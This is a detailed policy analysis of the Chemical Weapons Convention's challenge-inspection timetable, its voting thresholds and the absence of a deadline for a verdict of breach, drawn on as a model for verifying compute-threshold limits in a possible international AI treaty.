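# Chemical Weapons Convention inspection deadlines as a model for faster findings of breach in an AI treaty

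## What a finding of breach requires and why its speed matters

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspectors to check that its members comply. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Arms Control Association counts 193 member states. Four states remain outside the treaty: Israel, which signed it without going on to ratify, and South Sudan, North Korea and Egypt, which never signed. The treaty's challenge inspection procedure lets any member have inspectors sent at short notice to any site in another member state. *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) says that Iraq, for example, could request an inspection of the Pentagon if both countries had joined. Much of the procedure has deadlines of hours or days, and some drafts of an international agreement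 on advanced AI borrow from it.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it, and had no means of checking compliance. The Convention goes further. Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also requires members to destroy any they have. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the last declared stockpile was gone by 2023.

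The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) calls this rule the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but it was also the gas released at Ypres in the First World War. Inspectors who find tanks of chlorine therefore cannot establish a breach until they have also assessed what it is for and whether the quantity fits that use.

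The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention through three bodies. Under Article VIII of the Convention, *The Organization*, every member has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and oversees the other two. The Conference elects the 41 states of the Executive Council to two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and no state has a veto. The Council handles compliance from day to day. It decides matters of substance by two thirds of its full membership, or 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff. It consists of a Director-General, inspectors and support personnel, none of whom may take instructions from a government.

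### From suspicion to verdict

A finding of breach is a decision that a state has violated the treaty. Getting from a first suspicion to a finding takes three steps, each taken by different people. A government or the Secretariat raises a concern, inspectors establish the facts, and a council of states then decides whether those facts amount to a breach.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a government can put a formal question to a state it suspects, which then has 10 days to answer. It can also skip the question and request a challenge inspection. The Secretariat has fewer options. It must tell the Council about doubts from its own inspections that it has failed to resolve with the state concerned, but Dorn and Scott point out that the Director-General has no time limit for trying to resolve them. The Secretariat also cannot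 start a challenge inspection, because only member states can request one. If no government pursues a doubt, it can remain with the Director-General for as long as his talks with the state continue.

The final report of a challenge inspection contains factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspectors got. Trapp, a chemist who advised during the negotiations and then spent 13 years in the Secretariat, describes fact-finding as translation. Whether a state has broken the treaty is a legal and political question, and someone has to turn it into technical questions that can be answered from a sample or a production record, using accepted methods with a known margin of error. He cites the lawyer Thilo Marauhn for the view that inspectors should tie their facts to the specific accusation without prejudging the Council's conclusion.

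The Convention requires the Council to review the final report "as soon as it is presented" and address whether any non-compliance has occurred, but no clause expressly empowers any body to rule that a state is in breach. Dorn and Scott link this gap to the position of the United States, which for almost the whole negotiation wanted a clause forbidding such rulings. It gave way only in the final days, when nobody had the time or the will to redraft. Trapp reports that some negotiators thought each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide.

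Trapp and Dorn and Scott nonetheless conclude that the Council has an implied power to find a breach. Trapp infers it from the voting rules, which let the Council decide by majority when seeking consensus could block a prompt decision. Dorn and Scott infer it from the Council's right to ask a state to put a situation right, which makes little sense unless the Council has first decided that something is, or may well be, wrong. The inference looks sound, but governments can still reach their own verdicts. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia's army had broken the ban by using chemical weapons on Ukrainian soldiers, and it imposed sanctions. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the OPCW had opened no official investigation.

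A finding of breach matters because it can lead to action against the state responsible. If a state does not correct the problem by the Council's deadline, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference to suspend that state's rights under the treaty. The Conference may recommend collective measures for serious damage to the treaty's purpose, and it must bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Article VIII rules out removing a member, although Wasil writes that the OPCW can do so. The Council can ask for correction while it is still considering a doubt, but in practice 28 governments are unlikely to vote for much while they disagree about whether a breach took place.

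### The nuclear model that AI plans copy

Plans for an international AI agency usually start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, because it has decades of practice in checking whether states keep their promises. Wasil describes proposals under which a similar agency would track advanced computer chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Such plans tend to copy the IAEA's division of labour too. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of states. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out the same route in numbered steps, the third of which is a formal finding by the Board.

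The OPCW was modelled mainly on the IAEA, but the two differ in ways that affect speed. IAEA inspectors must determine whether a state is complying, while OPCW inspectors on a challenge inspection report only the facts. The IAEA's article on safeguards also sets no deadlines in days. The Director General must pass reports on "thereupon", and a state in breach has "a reasonable time" to correct itself.

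Iran shows how long that route can take. IAEA inspections from 2003 onwards revealed undeclared enrichment and plutonium work (Squassoni, 2005, *Iran's Nuclear Program*), but the Board took more than two years to make a formal finding. It adopted the resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Director General sent the file to the Security Council 133 days later, in a letter of 4 February 2006 that the UN Secretary-General circulated to its members (Annan, 2006).

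The IAEA Board could delay a finding of non-compliance against Iran because its rules set no deadlines, but it also delayed because enough of its members wanted to. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that the IAEA had routinely reported earlier violations by Iraq, Romania and North Korea to the Security Council under the same Statute. It attributes the difficulty to the lack of an agreed definition of non-compliance in a Board that traditionally decided by consensus.

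### What an AI treaty would prohibit

A ban on "prohibited AI training" needs a limit that inspectors can check, and the one most often discussed is an amount of computation. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold makes a training run unlawful, or subject to permission, once it uses more than a stated number of FLOP.

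Suppose a treaty drew the line at 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would then need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is over the line. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would get through that in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

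The IAEA took two years over Iran. If a council worked at that pace, a developer could finish some twenty 35-day training runs, one after another, before it reached its first verdict. The damage is also harder to undo than with a chemical stockpile. Inspectors can still find nerve agent in a bunker and a state can destroy it, but a finished run leaves a file of parameters that whoever holds it can copy and use, whatever the council decides later. To be useful, a finding under an AI treaty therefore needs to come while the run is still going, or at least before copies have spread.

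A compute threshold might make a breach easier to judge. Under the general purpose criterion, the Council has to judge what a chemical is for, whereas a report that a run used three times the permitted FLOP would leave a council less to argue about. The argument would probably shift to the inspectors' work: whether two linked runs count as one, whether later adjustments to a finished model count at all, and how reliable the logs are. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers who find more efficient training methods can build a more capable model under the same limit.

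No treaty in force bans such training, and the proposals of autumn 2026 have not been adopted. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a US bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but even if it passed, it would be only one country's law. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that states have governed global dangers before, including nuclear weapons, and must now do so for AI. Üzümcü was Director-General of the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations that September for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical solutions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that limits on developing the most advanced systems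 can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, inspectors could establish the facts about a suspected training run, but someone would still have to decide, by some deadline, whether they amounted to a breach.

### Four kinds of deadline

Deadlines in these treaties apply to different actions and bind different parties. A deadline for access binds the suspected state, which has to let inspectors in, while a deadline for a report binds the inspectors. A deadline for a verdict would bind the council of states, and a deadline for correction binds the state that the council has told to put things right. The 10-day limit for answering a formal question belongs with access, because the suspected state has to provide information.

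| Deadline for | Who has to meet it | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The suspected state | Fixed limits in hours for a challenge inspection | Access "at all times" to safeguarded material, with no count of hours |
| Report | The inspectors | Final report within 30 days of the end of a challenge inspection | None |
| Verdict | The council of states | None | None |
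| Correction | The state told to put things right | Whatever time the Council specifies | "A reasonable time" |

The Convention sets strict deadlines for inspectors and the states they visit. The Council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, but it has no deadline for acting on the final report.

A date for correction does not guarantee correction either. In 2003 the OPCW's members gave themselves two years to pass the national laws and set up the national offices that the treaty requires. Trapp records that the period proved too short and that the Conference had to agree on follow-up measures in 2005. In 2013, 97 states still had work to do on these requirements. Trapp also credits the 2003 plan with real progress over time, which the OPCW achieved by helping states that were behind and avoiding calling them non-compliant. That patience is appropriate when a state has yet to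 pass a law, but Trapp says the response to breaches of the basic ban has to be swift.

Deadlines for a verdict are the hardest of the four to write. If inspectors miss a deadline, their report is late, and if a state refuses to let them in, everyone can see the refusal. But a council of 41 governments may reach its deadline with only 25 of the 28 votes it needs for a finding of breach. The treaty must therefore already contain a default outcome, a rule for what happens if the deciding body has not acted in time. Under the Convention as it stands, the accused state continues without a finding against it.

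## The inspection timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article IX of the Convention covers the request for a challenge inspection and the Council's role in it. Part X of the Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the articles, contains most of the deadlines measured in hours. The rules also set a default outcome at the two points where a dispute could most easily delay an inspection, so the inspection proceeds even without agreement.

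### Asking a question first

Article IX encourages states to talk before requesting an inspection. In the text that the OPCW publishes, a state that receives a clarification request must answer as soon as possible, and no later than 10 days afterwards. The answer must contain enough information to settle the doubt and explain how that information settles it. But nobody has the job of judging whether an answer is good enough, and a dissatisfied government can only ask again or move to another procedure.

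A government can also put its question through the Council, which has 24 hours to pass it on and another 24 hours to return the answer, so a first exchange takes about 12 days at most. The requesting state can then have the Council ask for more information, and the Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence, but neither the second answer nor the experts' report has a deadline. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the US government's commentary on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, points out that the experts would have to report within 60 days to be of any use. After 60 days, or earlier if it thinks the matter urgent, a state can ask for a special session of the Conference. The request needs the support of a third of the members, which is 65 of 193, and the session normally has to open within 30 days. A state that waited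 out each of these periods would get its session after about 90 days, and the Conference could only recommend measures.

Governments put questions of this kind to Russia in 2021 and to Sudan from 2025, although they could have requested a challenge inspection straight away.

### What goes into a request

The request has to come from a government. In October 2025 the Director-General reminded the Council that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Before making a request, a government can ask him whether a team is ready to leave, without saying which state it suspects. The OPCW's first review conference asked the Secretariat to stay ready for challenge inspections and to keep the Council informed. The Director-General was still reporting on that readiness in July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical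 Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of Part X, lists what the request must contain. The requesting state must name the state it suspects, the point of entry (the airport or port where the inspectors will arrive), the size and type of the site, and the observer it would like to send. It must also identify the treaty provisions at issue, describe the possible breach and supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The American government reads that phrase as not obliging it to hand over sensitive intelligence. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within one hour, check at once that it is complete and, if necessary, help the requesting state fill the gaps.

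The request does not have to give the site's location. The requesting state can withhold the location until the Director-General needs it to notify the inspected state, which must happen at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that this makes it harder for the inspected state to learn in advance which site will be inspected. If that state has a seat on the Council, however, it sees the request when the other members do, though perhaps without the location.

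Part X does not fix the number of hours inspectors have to arrive after a request. They must come in "the minimum time possible", and the inspected state might not learn of the inspection until days after the request. Other rules remove some common causes of delay. A state can object to an inspector when the Secretariat first proposes listing that person, but not after it has received notice of an inspection. It also has no right to refuse the inspection. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, by contrast, allows states to refuse a challenge inspection, according to the American commentary.

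### The Council's 12 hours

The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) require it to meet within that time, although its members normally get at least 72 hours' notice of a meeting. It can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Under Article IX, states must refrain from unfounded requests, but weak evidence is not itself a ground for stopping an inspection, so a Council that found the evidence thin would have to call the request frivolous or abusive. The Council might also have to vote without knowing where the site is.

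Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all 41 members:

¾ × 41 = 30.75, which means 31 votes.

Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. Stopping an inspection still requires three quarters of all Council members, so excluding these two makes it harder. If both have seats, 39 members can vote and 31 of them must vote to stop the inspection, so nine can prevent this by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The number needed to prevent it is 10 if only one of the two states has a seat, and 11 if neither does.

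Members that owe two full years of contributions normally also lose their vote, but they still count towards the 41. If both parties to the dispute sat on the Council and three other members had lost their vote over arrears, six of the remaining 36 members would be enough to stop the Council from blocking the inspection.

These numbers are small for a Council whose seats are allocated by region. Western Europe and its partners, including the United States, hold 10 of the 41 seats. If the United States requested an inspection of a Council member from another region, the other nine Western members could ensure that it went ahead without attending the meeting.

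The Council also cannot block an inspection by delaying its decision. A simple majority of 21 members can adjourn a debate, a common way to put off an awkward decision, but here the 12 hours would run out and the inspectors would go. Under Article IX, the Council's deliberations must not delay the inspection, which proceeds unless the Council votes to stop it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this rule was a compromise with developing countries that wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place.

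### From the airport to the gate

Most of the remaining deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. The first step is to settle the perimeter, the outer boundary of the site. The requesting state proposes one, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state has 24 hours to accept it or propose an alternative, which must contain the whole requested area and should run close to it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the word "should" ultimately leaves the inspected state free to draw any line that contains the requested area.

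The inspected state must bring the team to the perimeter by hour 36. If the two sides still disagree about the line, it takes the inspectors to its own version, where they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate. If they fail, the alternative perimeter becomes the final one. The state therefore wins the argument over the boundary by default. It wins very little, though, because it must also let the inspectors inside the area originally requested by

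36 + 72 = 108 hours after they landed.

A state can have five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in, made up of the minimum 12 hours' notice and the four and a half days that follow.

Exit monitoring is the main safeguard against a state using those five days to remove evidence. From hour 12, the inspected state must record every vehicle that leaves the requested area by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or film the exits, or let members of the inspection team do so before the rest arrive. When the full team reaches the perimeter, it takes over the monitoring and can also inspect outgoing traffic, within limits it negotiates with the state. It cannot search people, private passenger cars leaving the area, or anything entering it.

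The safeguard has gaps. If the state gets only the minimum notice, nobody has to record anything for the first 24 hours (12 before the inspectors arrive and 12 after). For the next 24 hours, the state's own record may be the only one.

The team can also start collecting evidence as soon as it reaches the perimeter. In a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, inspectors may use monitoring instruments, wipe surfaces for residues and sample air, soil and waste water. They can do this even if the state spends 72 hours arguing about the boundary. The state might truck out a stock of shells before they arrive, but cleaning the soil and the drains would probably be harder.

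### The faster track for declared sites

The Convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons sites and many of their chemical plants. The timetable is much shorter for most of these. If the requested area fits inside the boundary the state declared, that boundary becomes the final perimeter and the two sides do not need to negotiate one. The state must bring the inspectors there within 24 hours of their arrival. It then has at most three hours to brief them and discuss their plan, so they get in within 27 hours of arriving. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, that is at most 39 hours after the state first heard of the inspection.

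According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the shorter track exists because routine inspections of the same sites come with 39 to 123 hours' notice before access. The drafters did not want a challenge inspection to give a state more warning than a routine one.

The faster track covers facilities for storing, destroying or producing chemical weapons, and plants that handle chemicals on the Convention's three control lists, called schedules. Declared factories that make only unlisted chemicals follow the slower rules, as does the rest of an industrial site around a plant that handles listed chemicals. Sites where a state developed chemical weapons follow a separate timetable, in which the two sides have 12 hours to negotiate at the perimeter and access begins by hour 36.

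The 81-hour difference between the two main tracks is therefore due to the lack of an agreed boundary. A treaty on AI could save much of that time by requiring states to register their large data centres in advance, with a perimeter for each. Registration would not speed up access to a data centre that a state had kept secret.

### What managed access lets a state withhold

A state meets the access deadline by letting the inspectors into the requested area by hour 108. The inspectors and the state then negotiate which places the team may enter, what it may do there and which samples it may take. These negotiated limits, called managed access, protect secrets unrelated to the treaty and determine what the inspectors see. Part X obliges the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", but the state may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and may take measures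 to protect national security.

Part X gives examples of what a state may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over equipment, displays and stores
- log off computers and turn off devices that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products
- have the inspectors pick a given number or share of buildings to visit, instead of seeing all of them
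- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

The list is open-ended, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that a state can interpret "sensitive installation" broadly because the treaty does not define the term. On the site's reading, the inspected state must agree to everything the team does inside the perimeter. The team therefore has to negotiate for interviews, photographs and access to documents, even though the general rules for inspections give it a right to all three.

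In return, a state that keeps something from the inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show them in another way that the object or building has nothing to do with the suspicion. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach, but according to the American commentary it does not have to give its reasons for invoking them. Inspectors may therefore be unable to tell a real military secret from an excuse. They can still report what happened, and they must assess in their final report how far the access they received enabled them to do their job.

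Managed access also uses up time. An inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines this period as the time from access until the team leaves the site, minus the briefings. Two days spent arguing about one building would leave the inspectors a day and a half. The limit is meant to protect the inspected state from an endless visit, but a state with something to hide can exploit it by drawing out such arguments.

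The access deadline may also be less strict for private property. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, constitutional limits on searches could sometimes delay or restrict access in the United States, and the country would not breach the treaty by following its constitutional procedures. Private companies own most of the computers that train the largest AI models, so the same exception in an AI treaty would apply often.

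Part XI of the Annex gives inspectors much stronger rights when they investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons. They may go to any area that an attack could have affected, visit hospitals and refugee camps, interview witnesses and collect whatever samples they consider necessary. They send a first situation report within 24 hours of arriving in the country. According to the American commentary, the rules on sampling are freer because states have less need to protect unrelated secrets in such cases.

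### From the inspection to the final report

The two governments in the dispute can learn what the inspectors found before the Council does. If the inspected state has accepted the requesting state's observer, Part X requires the team to keep the observer informed of its findings throughout the inspection, and the observer may contact the requesting state's embassy at any time. At the end of the inspection, the team meets the inspected state and gives it the preliminary findings in writing, according to *General Rules of Verification*, a copy of Part II of the Annex from the South African legal publisher Acts Online. The Council has to wait for the preliminary report, which is due 72 hours after the team returns to its normal place of work. The journey home has no fixed length. On the slowest permitted timetable, with a one-day journey, the Council would get its first written account about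 12 days after the inspectors landed.

The final report takes longer, mainly because the inspected state gets a chance to protect its secrets. The state receives a draft within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat considers the state's proposed changes and adopts them where it can. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* is missing part of the sentence that sets this deadline, which makes the 30 days seem to run from the report's distribution. The FAS copy has the full wording.

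The table counts hours and days from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry unless it gives another starting point. It assumes everyone takes the maximum time allowed.

| Step | Who has to act | Most declared sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the request | Director-General | 1 hour after the request | 1 hour after the request |
| Stop the inspection, if at all | Council | 12 hours after receiving the request | 12 hours after receiving the request |
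| Notify the inspected state | Director-General | At least 12 hours before arrival | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| Start recording departing vehicles | Inspected state | Hour 12 | Hour 12 |
| Accept the perimeter or propose another | Inspected state | Not needed | Hour 24 |
| Bring the team to the perimeter | Inspected state | Hour 24 | Hour 36 |
| Give access | Inspected state | Hour 27 | Hour 108 |
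| End the inspection | Inspectors | Hour 111 | Hour 192 |
| Submit the preliminary report | Inspectors | 72 hours after their return | 72 hours after their return |
| Show the draft final report to the inspected state | Secretariat | About day 25 | Day 28 |
| Submit the final report | Inspectors | About day 35 | Day 38 |
| Conclude whether there was a breach | Council | No date | No date |

For a site outside the faster track, the sum is

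108 + 84 = 192 hours, or 8 days, and 8 + 30 = 38 days.

The true maximum is somewhat longer, because the total leaves out the time between the request and the team's arrival, any closing briefing and any extension that the inspected state allows. Even so, a report in a little over five weeks is quick for arms control, and most of that time is spent writing and checking it. The faster track saves more than three days on access but only three days on the final report, which arrives on about day 35.

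The report that governments receive also contains fairly little detail. It summarises the inspectors' activities and factual findings "in a general way", while the details of the suspected breach go into an appendix that stays with the Secretariat. The requesting and inspected states can add their own assessments, and other members can send in their views. The Director-General must pass these on promptly, but the states have no deadline for writing them.

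### No date for the verdict

Article IX requires the Council to review the final report "as soon as it is presented" but sets no deadline for finishing the review. The Council has to address whether there was a breach, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost. The closest thing to a deadline is the Council's duty to inform the next session of the Conference of the outcome. That yearly session could be many months away, and Article IX provides no default outcome if the Council hasn't reached a conclusion by then.

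Scheduling a meeting would cause little delay. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page says that the Council holds three regular sessions a year but can meet between them, and its rules require it to do so without delay when a concern about compliance arises. With the usual 72 hours' notice, governments could be discussing the report three days after receiving it.

Reaching a finding of breach is harder, because it takes the 28 votes that the Council needs for any matter of substance. Any 14 members can therefore prevent one by withholding their support. The Western and Eastern European groups have 15 seats between them, so even if all 15 voted for a finding, they would still need 13 votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Article IX bars the accusing and accused states from voting on whether to stop an inspection, but it has no such rule for the review, in which both have a right to participate.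 An accused state that sits on the Council therefore appears to need only 13 other members to block a finding.

The Council can therefore let an inspection go ahead with the support of nine to 11 members, but it needs 28 to say what the inspection showed. It has generally worked by consensus, which gives a reluctant minority even more influence.

Several rules that speed up an inspection can delay the Council's decision once the report is in. A simple majority can adjourn the debate, and unlike at the inspection stage, no deadline expires while the Council waits. Forcing an early vote is also risky, because under the OPCW's rules of procedure the Council cannot reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two thirds of its members agree. A proposed finding that won 25 votes would fail, and its supporters would then need 28 votes to bring it back early. They might avoid this by submitting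 a new draft, but waiting until they are sure of 28 votes is safer.

Sources also disagree on whether the Council has the power to make a finding at all. Trapp thinks the power is implied, as do Dorn and Scott. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site says the Council may "address" a state's concerns but may not decide whether a breach has occurred. It calls the wording a compromise with developing countries that wanted an international body to decide. This is the reading of one government, which had argued against those countries. But a state that wanted to delay a verdict could rely on it, and the Council might then spend its first weeks debating its own powers.

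The drafters gave the Council a deadline for a different decision. Under Article X, a state that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can ask for help. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and report within 72, though he can extend the investigation by up to 72 hours at a time. The Council must meet within 24 hours of receiving a report and decide within the next 24, by a simple majority of 21 votes, whether to send more assistance. Deciding to send gas masks and medicine is easier than finding a state in breach, but Article X shows that states accepted a time limit on the Council's own decisions, and a lower voting threshold, when they thought speed mattered enough.

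Even if the Council did reach a conclusion, the treaty sets few deadlines for the next steps. Under Article VIII, the Council consults the states involved and sets a deadline for any correction. It can also inform all members, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures. If the state misses the deadline, the Council must recommend suspending its rights under Article XII before the Conference can do so, and that recommendation again requires 28 votes. The Conference decides by two thirds of those present and voting, after a 24-hour pause to seek consensus, so abstentions do not count against a proposal there. The Council can request a special session of the Conference, which normally has to open within 30 days. In a grave and urgent case, it can take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

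Adding a deadline for the verdict now would be very difficult. Article XV has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, but it expressly excludes Part X and does not apply to the main text, which includes Article IX. Changing either Part X or Article IX therefore requires a formal amendment. A majority of all members must vote for the amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it, so a single government could block the deadline indefinitely.

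## A vote to block or a vote to approve: the treaty negotiations and the nuclear test-ban treaty

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote to stop it. This is a blocking vote, which negotiators called a "red light". Under an approving vote, or "green light", an inspection takes place only if enough members vote for it. Governments argued for eight years about the terms of challenge inspections before settling on the blocking vote in 1992. Four years later they chose an approving vote for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

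### The American demand of 1984

The negotiators met in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms control talks. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide written for a UN research institute during the talks, describes how the question of checking compliance came to dominate them. The 1972 ban on biological weapons was a short treaty with simple procedures. The United States and the United Kingdom in particular would not accept anything so simple for chemical weapons, which armies had used repeatedly and valued more than biological ones.

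In February 1984 the British delegation argued that inspectors who only visited declared sites would miss some violations. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984) therefore called for challenge inspections on top of routine ones. On 18 April, US Vice President George Bush brought a complete draft treaty to Geneva. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes its centrepiece as inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. She writes that it shocked other governments, because until then states had checked each other's compliance from a distance, with satellites and spies. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine inspections on each other's territory, and did so only from 1988, under their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

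The Soviet government attacked the draft in a pamphlet, *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, now online at the Marxists Internet Archive. It accepted in principle that international inspectors should look into suspected violations, but objected to giving them automatic, unhindered access within 24 hours and without a stated reason. It expected inspectors to flood the socialist countries and learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

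The pamphlet also objected that the American plan applied only to sites that a government owned or controlled. In the Soviet Union that meant every factory, while most American chemical plants were private and would have been exempt. Western and non-aligned states that had nationalised part of their industry would have had the same problem as the Soviet Union. The pamphlet is propaganda, and it accuses Washington of wanting the draft to fail so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. But its complaint about ownership was fair, and the negotiators eventually met it by having the Convention cover any site on a state's territory, whoever owns it. An AI treaty that copied the 1984 wording would leave out most of the data centres that train large models.

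### From open doors to managed access

Britain, like the Soviet Union, feared espionage. In *Inspections on Request* (1990), Cooper, who was technical adviser to the British delegation, lists the places a challenge inspection could reach, including nuclear missile plants, communications sites and military command centres. A government could not protect such a site by denying that it existed. The British responded by working out in advance how little they needed to hide at each site and offering the inspectors everything else.

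Cooper argued for this because a government with secrets wants inspectors to leave quickly, and they leave sooner if they trust their hosts. In early British trials, inspectors who had fought for access to a building and then found it empty became more suspicious and demanded more. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the British therefore tried letting inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers and enter them after staff had covered the sensitive parts of the contents.

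Letting inspectors choose which bunkers to open works better as a deterrent than as proof that no bunker holds chemical weapons, since a state that hides something cannot know which ones they will pick. If one bunker in ten held chemical shells, inspectors who opened two would miss it four times out of five. Cooper thought that a free choice more or less ruled out chemical weapons in any of the bunkers, which is too strong.

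By then the Soviet Union was no longer the main obstacle. A news chronology printed with Cooper's article records that in August 1990 American and Soviet negotiators reached preliminary agreement on two trial challenge inspections between the two countries. That month Pakistan opposed a separate proposal for "ad hoc" inspections. It saw them as disguised challenge inspections and feared that the Secretariat would become political if it could start them. The Convention gives the Secretariat no such power. Ambassador Hyltenius, the Swedish chairman of the talks, was still consulting governments on challenge inspections, without result. The governments had agreed to call them "inspections on request", a softer name that the final text does not use.

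The United States also moved away from its 1984 demand. On 15 July 1991 it proposed new rules for challenge inspections, with the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991) contains the results of another round of consultations, which the chairman of the talks circulated that October as a basis for further drafting.

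### The compromise of June 1992

On 22 June 1992, the chairman presented a complete text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). Four days later he explained his choices in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which sets out the rival positions without naming the governments behind them.

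| Issue | What different groups wanted | Draft of June 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare for inspectors | A few hours, 72 hours, 144 hours or even six months | Up to 48 hours normally, 120 hours at most |
| Access | Almost unrestricted access, managed access, or in exceptional cases only a flight over the site | Managed access, with at least individual inspectors admitted in exceptional cases |
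| Starting the inspection | No Council involvement, approval by two thirds of the Council, or a right to stop it only by consensus | Three quarters of all Council members can stop it |
| An observer from the requesting state | A right to send one, or none at all | One may come if the inspected state agrees |
| The Council's conclusion | A formal decision, or none | Measures if needed, without a formal decision |

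The governments that wanted the Council to have a say, including developing countries, feared that a powerful state could harass others by demanding one inspection after another on thin evidence, and that each inspection would expose secrets and imply guilt. Some also wanted quotas on the number of inspections a state could request or receive. Opponents replied that quotas would make an exceptional measure look routine. The draft did not include any quotas.

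Governments on the other side wanted the Secretariat to carry out a request without questioning it, because they saw an inspection as a sovereign state's right. An approving vote would also have allowed the Council to protect a violator. The Council had 40 planned seats in June 1992, so approval by two thirds would have needed 27 votes, and any 14 members could have prevented an inspection by withholding their support. Under the chairman's rule, stopping one took

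¾ × 40 = 30 votes.

The Council later gained one more seat, which raised the number of votes needed to block an inspection to 31. Requiring consensus would have made blocking even harder, since a single ally of the requesting state could have prevented it. The chairman's version let the Council reject a request that nearly all members thought abusive, but did not let a minority do so.

The wording also changed what the Council would have to discuss. Under a blocking vote, members who want to stop an inspection have to show that the request is frivolous or abusive, and the requesting state does not have to prove that its suspicion is strong enough. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, makes this point in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), and concludes that a challenge inspection would follow almost automatically from a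 request.

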